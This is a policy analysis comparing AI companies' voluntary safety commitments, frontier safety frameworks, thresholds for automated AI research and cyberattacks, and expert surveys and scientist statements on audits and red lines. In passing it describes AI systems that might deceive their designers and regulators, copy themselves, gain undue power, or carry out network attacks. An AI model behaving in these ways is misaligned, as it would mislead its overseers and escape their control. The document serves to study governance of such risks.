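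European officials have more power than private evaluators in such a dispute. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access, including to source code, and fine a developer that doesn't provide it. Neither declaration includes a consequence for refusal, but the Act's fines for refusing access cover only evaluations that the Commission decides to carry out.

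The code also shows that an exception need not be vague. Before release, a developer must normally have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. The developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. Outsiders can check whether a company published such a call, but they have no comparable way to check its private judgement that outside evaluation was not "appropriate".

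## What companies did with the White House and Seoul commitments

If signatories read a promise differently, they should also carry it out differently. AI companies have made two large sets of voluntary safety promises, to the White House from July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Researchers have since compared both sets with what the companies then did.

### Eight promises to the White House

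Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about dangers with governments and one another, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

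Even the scope of the commitments varied. The July text covered models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read literally, the July text therefore required nothing of a signatory that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the original text. They searched the companies' own publications, ignoring leaks and press reports, and gave a point where they found enough public evidence. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled disagreements.

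The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, though half of them made no audio or image models and most of those companies got their points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Public reporting was next at 64%. Companies averaged only 35% on red-teaming and 34% on rewards for reporting flaws.

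Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points in the first calculation and full marks in the second. Eleven companies scored zero in the first calculation.

The scores measure what companies have disclosed, which may be much less than what they have done, so a zero does not mean that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well without saying how, since a description of the defences could help a thief.

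The scores also differ by type of company. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues also found that the July 2023 signatories scored higher than the September ones, but six of the seven July signatories were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average of 45%, which suggests that signing early mattered less than being a leading developer.

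### Did companies keep the definite promises better?

Wang and colleagues complained that none of the eight commitments specified how much was enough. A company that promises to red-team its models may not know how much red-teaming the White House wanted, or whether outsiders or its own staff should do most of it. A promise to protect children could mean supervising the young children who use a model or preventing it from generating abuse images. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, and the team named ambiguous wording as a main cause.

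Some companies interpreted the commitments in surprising ways. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing documents about its models' abilities and limitations. Under that interpretation, the promise to share information adds nothing to the separate promise to report publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Salesforce claimed credit for a scheme that rewards people for finding software flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

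The vagueness explanation predicts such divergence. It would be more useful to know whether companies kept definite promises better than vague ones. The table below covers seven of the 30 questions and gives the number of companies that earned a point on each. The middle column is a rough judgement about the original wording, not part of the study.

| Promise | Wording | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
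|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Fairly definite | 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Loose | 12 |
| Red-team models internally | Loose about how much | 7 |
| Red-team for every risk on a list | Fairly definite | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Loose | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Fairly definite | 1, or 2 with Palantir |
| Help citizens understand AI | Loose | 0 |

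The companies' scores show no obvious link to how loosely the promises were worded, and a link would have been hard to interpret. The researchers had to choose a standard for scoring each loose promise, and they chose lenient ones. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Such leniency raises the scores for loose promises. Definite promises may also be harder to keep or riskier to describe in public. Nobody has separated the effect of wording from that of difficulty for the White House commitments, as Linos and Pegram did for human rights institutions, or measured what the companies were doing before they signed.

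The red-teaming results come closest to a fair comparison, because they cover the same measure at two levels of detail. Ten companies had published evidence of some red-teaming, internal or external. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the dangers on the White House's list, which runs from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Some drop was inevitable, since any company that tests for everything on the list has also done some red-teaming. But a drop from ten to two suggests that most of the companies that kept the general promise had not kept the specific one, or at least had not shown that they had.

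### What the Seoul companies had to decide

The twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every framework published between the summit and September 2026 and found documents from only twelve developers. About a year and a half after the deadline, therefore, at least eight signatories had published no framework. This is a breach rather than a different reading of the commitment, because "publish a framework" cannot mean that a company may publish none. A signatory might have a defense if it no longer develops frontier models, but it would have to say so.

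The companies that did publish had to interpret a much looser promise, to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The promise doesn't specify who judges this, so each company decides for itself which risks are severe, which tests reveal them and which safeguards are adequate. A company may define a threshold by what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a weapon, or by an amount of expected harm. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it still has to decide what is sufficient.

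*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) cites METR's finding that, of twelve published policies, nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. The paper also compares the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

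### Three thresholds for automated AI research

AI systems that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that safeguards could not keep pace. All three companies have a threshold for this, and the table shows the parts that concern speed. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July. OpenAI's dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework. Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025, and the company has since added "tracked capability levels" for some dangers in version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

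| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast** | "Double the rate of progress" | A new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | "Substantially accelerating" |
| **Compared with** | The rate expected without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained rate so far without it | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Historical rates" |
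| **For how long** | Two years' progress in one year | "Several months" | Not stated |
| **Is a forecast enough?** | Yes, if the company "expects" the doubling | Not stated | No, the model must already have had this effect |

Anterola and colleagues compared the two numerical thresholds by calculating how much extra progress each represents. If a company's models normally improve at a steady rate, and that rate rises to *g* times normal for *m* months, the company gains (*g* − 1) × *m*/12 extra years of progress. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling for a year, comes to (2 − 1) × 12/12 = 1 extra year. OpenAI's, a fivefold increase for "several months", comes to (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1 extra year if "several" means three. If it means six, the total is two extra years, so the undefined word "several" can double the extra progress OpenAI tolerates before it acts.

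They propose a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They took the figure from OpenAI because it is the least demanding of the numerical thresholds, and they regard the other companies as having implicitly accepted it. DeepMind's wording is compatible with the figure because "substantially" could mean almost any number. The proposed threshold is a lowest common denominator, but it is precise enough for outsiders to check against published benchmark scores. A company could still quadruple the speed of AI progress without crossing it.

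A company's choice of number can determine whether a given speedup meets its threshold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it scored 16 points higher on the company's own index of benchmark results than a model from 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with roughly 16 for the earlier models that Anterola and colleagues used as a baseline. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast, which is above Anthropic's factor of two but below OpenAI's factor of five. This doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, because the acceleration had lasted only four months and added about 0.6 years of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold also applies only if AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration.

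In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day before the filing, Anthropic had published a statement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the company's wording covers expected as well as observed progress. The same forecast would not have triggered any action under DeepMind's wording.

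The thresholds also trigger different measures. Once Anthropic's models can automate research, the company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work, pursue unusually ambitious security projects and have outsiders review its published risk reports. It recommends stricter conditions for the whole industry, including a strong argument that nobody could use the model or its stolen weights to cause a catastrophe, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

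This policy is consistent with Anthropic's Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, but only if a risk counts as tolerable when a competitor would otherwise take it. Someone who thinks a severe risk is intolerable no matter who takes it would call the policy a retreat. The Seoul wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and this disagreement is much more serious than one about whether "several" means three or six.

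### Similar words, different results

The three policies use more similar wording on biological weapons, at least for the lower of the two levels that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. DeepMind's covers models that help "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". All three companies seem to be concerned with amateurs who would fail without help.

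Anterola and colleagues warn that this convergence "is only textual". OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model enables people to do, whereas DeepMind's depends on how much harm is likely to result. A model would cross OpenAI's threshold and not DeepMind's if it helped novices a great deal but added little expected harm, perhaps because few novices want to make a weapon or because they couldn't obtain the ingredients.

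In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each treated a new model as having reached this level, as a precaution, while DeepMind judged that its Gemini 3 Pro had not. The models may have differed in ability, the tests may have differed in difficulty, or the companies may mean different things by "serious help". Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the companies rely heavily on internal tests.

Anthropic found its own wording difficult to apply. In April 2026 it acknowledged that it could not be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold. It also acknowledged that its higher threshold, read literally, covered "many models already", since they could significantly help expert teams working on new weapons. Anthropic considered this reading too literal, because it had written the sentence to describe a much graver danger. In May it revised the higher threshold "to better track the threat model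 of concern". To pass it, a model now has to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whose expertise such a team would otherwise need.

The change can be read as a correction or as a loosening. The new version is more specific, and a threshold that every leading model already exceeds is not much use as a warning. But the company worked out what it had meant only when its models met the threshold as written. If this can happen to a single author with full control over the text, twenty signatories are unlikely to have shared an exact understanding of "intolerable".

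Companies with different policies have already responded differently to models that can carry out cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk under its framework, added safeguards and set up a scheme to give trusted users access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, but no procedure in Anthropic's policy applied, because the company had dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds two months earlier after failing to define a threshold for them.

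Anthropic could still take precautions that its policy did not require, and it had reserved the right to pause development whenever it saw fit, but these measures were discretionary, not triggered by a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no equivalent level for its own models.

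### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and they cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

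Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores compare what companies have written down with the practice of much older industries, which includes many things that are not in the Seoul text. The median therefore does not mean that the typical company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. The scores also do not measure conduct, since a company may do more or less than it has written down.

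The study found that a company adopting the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, compared with 34% for Anthropic, the highest scorer. If the companies had all chosen the same provisions, the combined score would be no higher than Anthropic's. Each company has made some commitments that others have avoided, so the low scores do not come from a shared view of what is feasible.

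Companies did particularly badly on thresholds, with every one scoring below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. The companies wrote these documents alone, so the hedges did not come from diplomatic negotiation.

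### Changes that companies did not point out

A company can also change what its framework means by revising it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what would trigger the action or how strong the obligation was. For the eight revisions that the companies explained, he checked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn of each change.

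| What the company's explanation revealed | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general type of commitment affected | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about it | 118 | 30% |

Under a strict definition, 64% of the changes were silent, meaning readers could not tell from the explanation what had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient definition, 30% were silent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them.

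Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place. Companies were silent about 70% of these changes on the strict definition, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting those as improvements lowers the share of weakenings to 48% of all material changes. A count can't show whether the frameworks got weaker overall, since one lost threshold may matter more than ten new promises to keep records.

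The method also has a significant weakness in that Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and all the checks on it, and no other person coded the documents independently. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The models agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether a company had announced it, so the exact rates of unannounced changes are uncertain. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, those rates were slightly lower, and the changes still tended to weaken commitments.

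DeepMind and OpenAI both replaced specific wording they had already written with vaguer wording. DeepMind's threshold for AI research once specified progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version dropped both the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the next version, all that remained of this was a clause that left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes didn't mention it.

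Other revisions have made commitments clearer. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research after readers noticed that "doubling" could refer either to the speed of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the speed of progress. The company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu checked the full revision and found that this copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed two. Anthropic had published no marked-up copy for its largest revision, two months earlier, and readers could not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes from its announcement.

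### Are the companies experimenting?

The companies can reasonably defend this variety. Nobody yet knows how to measure these dangers well, so it may be better for several companies to try different thresholds than for all of them to adopt the same bad one. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it hopes to become more specific over time.

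Anthropic's early experience gives this some weight. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. The company once missed the deadline by three days to do the tests better, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The policy also required a safety margin, so that testers would have warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic expressed the margin as a sixfold increase in scale, then found that nobody could predict a model's abilities accurately enough to confirm it. An outsider could have checked whether the company followed such a rule, but the rule would not have made anyone safer.

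Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI took a similar view of the 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argued that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping commitments it won't follow. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

For the variety to work as an experiment, though, developers would need to use comparable tests, publish the results and explain which provisions they had abandoned and why. Anthropic has done some of this by publishing its lapses and most of its edits. The general record is poor, because companies rely on internal tests and have made a number of changes without announcing them. If the experiments succeed, companies should also move towards the same answers.

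There are some signs that companies' frameworks are converging. Their wording on amateurs and biological weapons has become similar, and the Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how to implement the frameworks. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared ways of reporting incidents. Laws that require frameworks may make them more alike, but so far some companies have responded by writing a second document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, while its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for legal requirements. The legal documents could therefore converge while the companies' own thresholds remain as varied as before.

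Immature science can explain why companies disagree about how to test whether a model could help someone create a new pathogen, but not why a company hasn't written down who may stop a release or whether its internal auditors will check that staff followed the policy. Older industries settled such questions long ago. If immature science were the main obstacle, the frameworks should score much higher on governance than on risk analysis, but Stelling and colleagues found medians of 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for appointing an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% for that role, which shows that a company can describe it in some detail.

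## An expert survey in which nearly everyone agreed

Negotiators have a reason to make a text vaguer, because a party that objects to it may refuse to sign. This pressure is absent in an anonymous survey, where each respondent can reject a statement without stopping others from accepting it. If the agreement on evaluations and audits came only from bargaining, it should be weaker in a survey.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey that asked experts what "AGI labs" should do. It took place in the spring of 2023, half a year before the Bletchley summit. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. The labs were the companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta. The team invited 92 people, and 51 answered.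 Of those, 25 worked at one of these companies, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations.

### Fifty statements

Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". On average, they agreed with every statement. The typical statement had 85% support, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were negative. Support reached 98% (50 of 51 people) for third-party audits, red-teaming and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The audit statement reads: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models."

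So broad agreement doesn't require a negotiation, but it may still require loose wording. The researchers condensed complicated proposals into a sentence or two each, and they suspect that this abstract framing raised agreement. They call the result "a feature, not a bug", since others can work out the details of whatever has broad support. They also didn't specify when companies should act, so one respondent may have had the next year in mind and another the last few years before AGI.

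Few respondents can have thought hard about such details, because the median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. The experts endorsed audits almost unanimously, but some of them were still asking how an audit would work. At a workshop held while the survey was open, 21 of the invited experts discussed obstacles to best practices. They mentioned the lack of criteria for judging audits and evaluations, and asked how outsiders could examine a model without exposing sensitive information.

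Respondents could also suggest practices missing from the list. They suggested 50, but only two of these came from more than one person. Some variety was inevitable, because the list already contained the obvious ideas. Still, people can agree with a statement someone else has written much more easily than they can come up with the same one independently.

### Did specific or costly measures lose support?

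Several statements cover the same subject at different levels of detail or difficulty. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed, with the share who agreed strongly in brackets.

| General statement | Agreed | More specific or demanding statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 98% (92%) | Treat major updates like new models, and repeat the assessment | 80% (45%) |
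| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 98% (92%) | Treat internal use like external release, and assess it first | 78% (28%) |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98% (86%) | Pause development if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" appear | 92% (75%) |
| Commission third-party audits before deployment | 98% (84%) | Let researchers from rival labs scrutinise models before deployment | 59% (18%) |
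| Take "adequate measures" against espionage | 97% (71%) | Eventually match or exceed the security of intelligence agencies | 88% (59%) |

Support falls in every row. The first two rows are the most informative, because each sets a measure that almost everyone strongly supported beside a statement applying it to a particular situation. But Schuett and colleagues did not design the statements as pairs, and only 36 to 39 people answered the optional ones, which include those on internal use, rival labs and espionage.

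Precision alone doesn't seem to reduce support. Nearly all respondents (96%) agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs. Support was lower for notifying the same two audiences before deploying a powerful model, at 73% for governments and 42% for other labs. Vague statements don't always get wide support either. Only 56% agreed that companies should notify "parties who will be negatively affected", and 22% didn't know.

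The burden on the company explains the ranking better. Four of the five statements with the lowest average scores would have companies involve outsiders before a release. The fifth would forbid them to deploy models "much more capable than any existing models", the kind of release they compete to make. Yet few respondents opposed even these measures outright, with 16% against the ban and 13% against notifying other labs. Most who didn't support them were neutral or unsure.

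None of the 50 statements is concrete enough to show how much the experts would agree on a concrete measure. The audit statement specifies who commissions the audit and roughly when, but not what the auditors may see, what standard they apply or what happens after a bad result. An audit at any of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed would satisfy it.

Anonymity does not remove self-interest either. Company staff gave lower average scores than everyone else to pausing (1.36 against 1.91) and to notifying a government (0.55 against 1.23). But they supported scrutiny by rival labs more than others did, and none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant. The paper also reports that company staff agreed more than academics overall, with averages of 1.54 and 1.16. That finding is doubtful, because the paper's own figures for the 50 statements average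 1.42 for company staff and 1.45 for academics.

### What the reviewers objected to

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the survey in May 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both reviewers rated the paper highly and discloses a minor conflict of interest in one of the reviews.

The first reviewer worried that the sample favoured people who already wanted strict safety norms. The researchers had looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they knew. This selection matters more for the robustness explanation than for the headline figures, because the survey largely left out people who think AGI is a distraction from other dangers. The survey also didn't ask respondents which dangers they had in mind or why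 they agreed. The shared-source explanation remains possible too, since Stuart Russell, who helped found IDAIS that October, was one of the respondents.

The second reviewer noted a possible circularity. The researchers took some statements from what the companies already did or planned to do, then asked a sample that was about half company staff whether companies should do these things. The results partly support this concern. The two highest-scoring measures, risk assessments before deployment and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, were already in use at some companies. The researchers could not find chief risk officers, board risk committees or internal audit teams at any of the companies, and these measures scored lower, with between 79% and 86% support. But pausing the development of dangerous models had 92% support, although it was not standard practice in 2023.

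The most damaging objection is that people can support a measure in principle without accepting the sacrifices it requires. The first reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red-teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a company's products. The responses don't show this, because the survey's statements on red-teaming and audits don't mention delays or costs. A few other statements would require companies to give something up, for example by pausing development, but they don't specify how long a delay respondents should accept. Someone who wants a two-day audit and someone who would hold a model back for six months could both tick "strongly agree".

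### An older result about democracy

Political scientists met the same problem decades earlier. Many theorists believed that a democracy could survive only if its citizens agreed on fundamental principles, but few had checked whether citizens did. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed a random 1% of registered voters in two American university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida.

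The interviewers read out five general statements, such as that democracy is the best form of government and that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of respondents agreed with each. The interviewers also read out ten statements that applied these principles to particular cases, such as whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the city and whether only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on spending taxes.

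Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten statements. On six of them, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. Most voters in Ann Arbor gave the undemocratic answer on four, and most in Tallahassee did so on six. People with more education were more consistent, but they reached 90% agreement on only three statements in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee. About four-fifths of them were willing to keep non-taxpayers out of the referendum, although voters had almost unanimously agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy.

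This is a stronger specification test than the AI survey, because the particular cases follow logically from the general principles. Giving every citizen an equal say, for example, means letting citizens who pay no tax vote. By contrast, someone can consistently want risk assessments for new models but think them unnecessary for updates.

The test was also harsh, because five of the ten specific statements concerned Communists or Black candidates for mayor, at a time when many white Americans were hostile to both. The wording may have exaggerated the contrast between general and specific statements, since people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and agreement was the democratic answer to all five general statements but only four of the ten specific ones. That tendency can't fully explain the contrast, because three of those four also divided both towns. The AI survey has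 a similar weakness, as agreeing with any of its 50 statements meant asking companies to be more careful.

Prothro and Grigg found one case in which people acted more tolerantly than their survey answers suggested. In Tallahassee, 42% of respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but a Black candidate had campaigned there a few months earlier without obstruction. AI companies may likewise accept specific tests in practice that they would oppose in a questionnaire, though their record on the White House and Seoul promises gives more reason to expect the reverse.

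This applies only partly to the AI survey, because experts should notice the implications of a general statement about their subject sooner than voters do. But the voters agreed almost unanimously on the general statements and still divided over particular cases. The 98% of experts who agreed on audits could likewise disagree seriously about any given audit.

### Surveys since 2025

Some recent surveys of AI experts cover other topics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe various harms might be and who should deal with them. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) covers priorities for technical research. Three others are more relevant to whether experts still agree when asked a harder question.

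*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 24 American experts, who assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in early 2025. They were uncertain about both the desirability and the feasibility of most measures, and grew more sceptical about feasibility with each round. They rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising measures, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising.

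The experts in the two surveys answered different questions, which could explain why support for audits appeared to collapse from 98% within two years. The earlier question was what companies should do, whereas RAND's was which laws and policies would change companies' behaviour and could realistically be adopted. An expert could want every company to commission audits and still expect Congress to reject a law requiring them. The two panels also differed, and 24 people is a small group. The RAND results do show that support for audits as a practice doesn't imply support for compulsory audits.

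A broader question about regulation produced a very different figure. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 111 such people that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, began on 30 April 2026. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 93% favoured mandatory regulations to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI. However, "regulations" could mean anything from a duty to report break-ins to a licence for every model. National security officials may also be more willing than the RAND panel to accept compulsory rules, and they had just seen what newer models could do in cyberattacks. The contrast with RAND fits the vagueness explanation, but any of these differences could have produced it.

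Forcing experts to rank measures may expose disagreement that a scale hides, but it can also create differences that the experts don't believe in. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and a few people from industry, in two rounds in mid-2024. Some respondents complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer and that many of the options seemed equally important, so the researchers dropped rankings from the second round.

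Rating scales can show agreement on too many statements to help a company or regulator choose among them. Ojanen and colleagues counted agreement above 80% as a high level of consensus, and 38 of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey would meet that standard. Respondents in Ojanen and colleagues' study considered some policies, such as giving citizens a larger role, desirable but unlikely to happen. They did agree that whether European AI rules last will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on the rules' scope or technical detail.

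None of these surveys gave the same experts both a loose and a strict version of one measure. Researchers could easily do this by asking experts whether companies should commission outside audits, then whether they should still do so if an audit takes 30 days, if the auditors publish their findings, and if a bad result stops the release.

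## Concrete measures that scientists agreed on

The one-line statements in the 2023 survey contained few details to disagree about. The scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), by contrast, met for days at a time and signed whole pages of proposals. Chinese and Western researchers there agreed on who must prove what and on how much money to spend. They should have struggled to agree on these details if safety measures recurred only because their wording was loose.

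### What the scientists asked for

The first statement came from a meeting near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, lists the statement's 19 signatories. The IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice repeat most of the first statement's measures.

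| | Oxford, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registration** | Compulsory for creating, selling or using models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | For models and training runs above a threshold of capability or computing power | One of a minimum set of measures that an international body would make sure states adopt |
| **Proof of safety** | Developers satisfy regulators that a model will not cross red lines | Developers "convincingly demonstrate" this | Above a threshold, developers submit a safety case before deployment |
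| **Outside checks** | Independent audits of developers' security and models | An international audit of each country's regulations | Independent audits before deployment, with access to staff, systems and records |

The demand for proof would change practice the most. Under ordinary testing, a developer may release a model unless someone finds a problem with it. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability in seven out of ten models that have it. The other three pass, and their developers release them. The signatories in Beijing put the burden of proof on developers, so a clean result from that test would not be enough. A developer would also need evidence that the test would have caught the problem, or some other argument, such as a mathematical proof.

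The Venice signatories described this proof as a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. They also proposed "early-warning thresholds", set at levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited tests. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case for a model above them before the developer trained it further or deployed it.

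A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on AI systems that deceive their makers. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatories wanted compulsory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after deployment, and red lines that are global and "verifiable". An international body would coordinate the standards for checking the red lines. This goes further on verification than the Beijing statement, which lists red lines but leaves the methods for testing them to later work.

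### Vague words in the red lines

Only the first of the five Beijing red lines is fairly exact. It rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The other four each depend on one vague word. A system should not "unduly" increase its power, "substantially" help people design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious" financial losses, or "consistently" mislead its designers and regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.

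Suppose a firm lets an AI agent manage an investment fund, and the agent turns $10 million into $100 million and hires contractors. The agent then controls more money and people, with its owners' approval. Signatories could disagree about whether this is ordinary success or undue power for any machine.

People can already disagree about whether AI systems have crossed the cyberattack line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview have both completed the simulated attack on a company network. Since the line concerns what a system is able to do, both models have arguably crossed it. But nobody knows whether they would have succeeded against a defended network or how much money the victim would have lost, so one can also argue that they haven't.

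These words are less damaging than the hedges in the Seoul commitments, because the red lines still apply even though their exact position is unclear. The Beijing signatories knew the work was unfinished and asked for methods to "operationalize" the red lines before any system came close to crossing them. More than two years later, the 2026 Singapore Consensus still listed "clear, operationalizable red lines" among its research priorities.

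Registration has a similar gap because neither the Oxford nor the Beijing statement gives a numerical threshold. Two signatories could agree to register "the most advanced" models when one means five models and the other means five hundred.

### The one-third share

The most exact figure in the scientists' texts is the share of AI spending they proposed for safety, which was one third. It came from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which 25 researchers released on 24 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023). *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, so devoting a third of spending to it would have been a large change.

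| Text | Who should pay | How much | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Science* paper | Major technology companies and public funders | At least a third of their AI research budgets | Safety and ethical use |
| Oxford | Leading developers and government agencies | At least a third | Safety; for agencies, academic and non-profit research on safety and governance |
| Beijing | Developers and government funders | At least a third | Safety |
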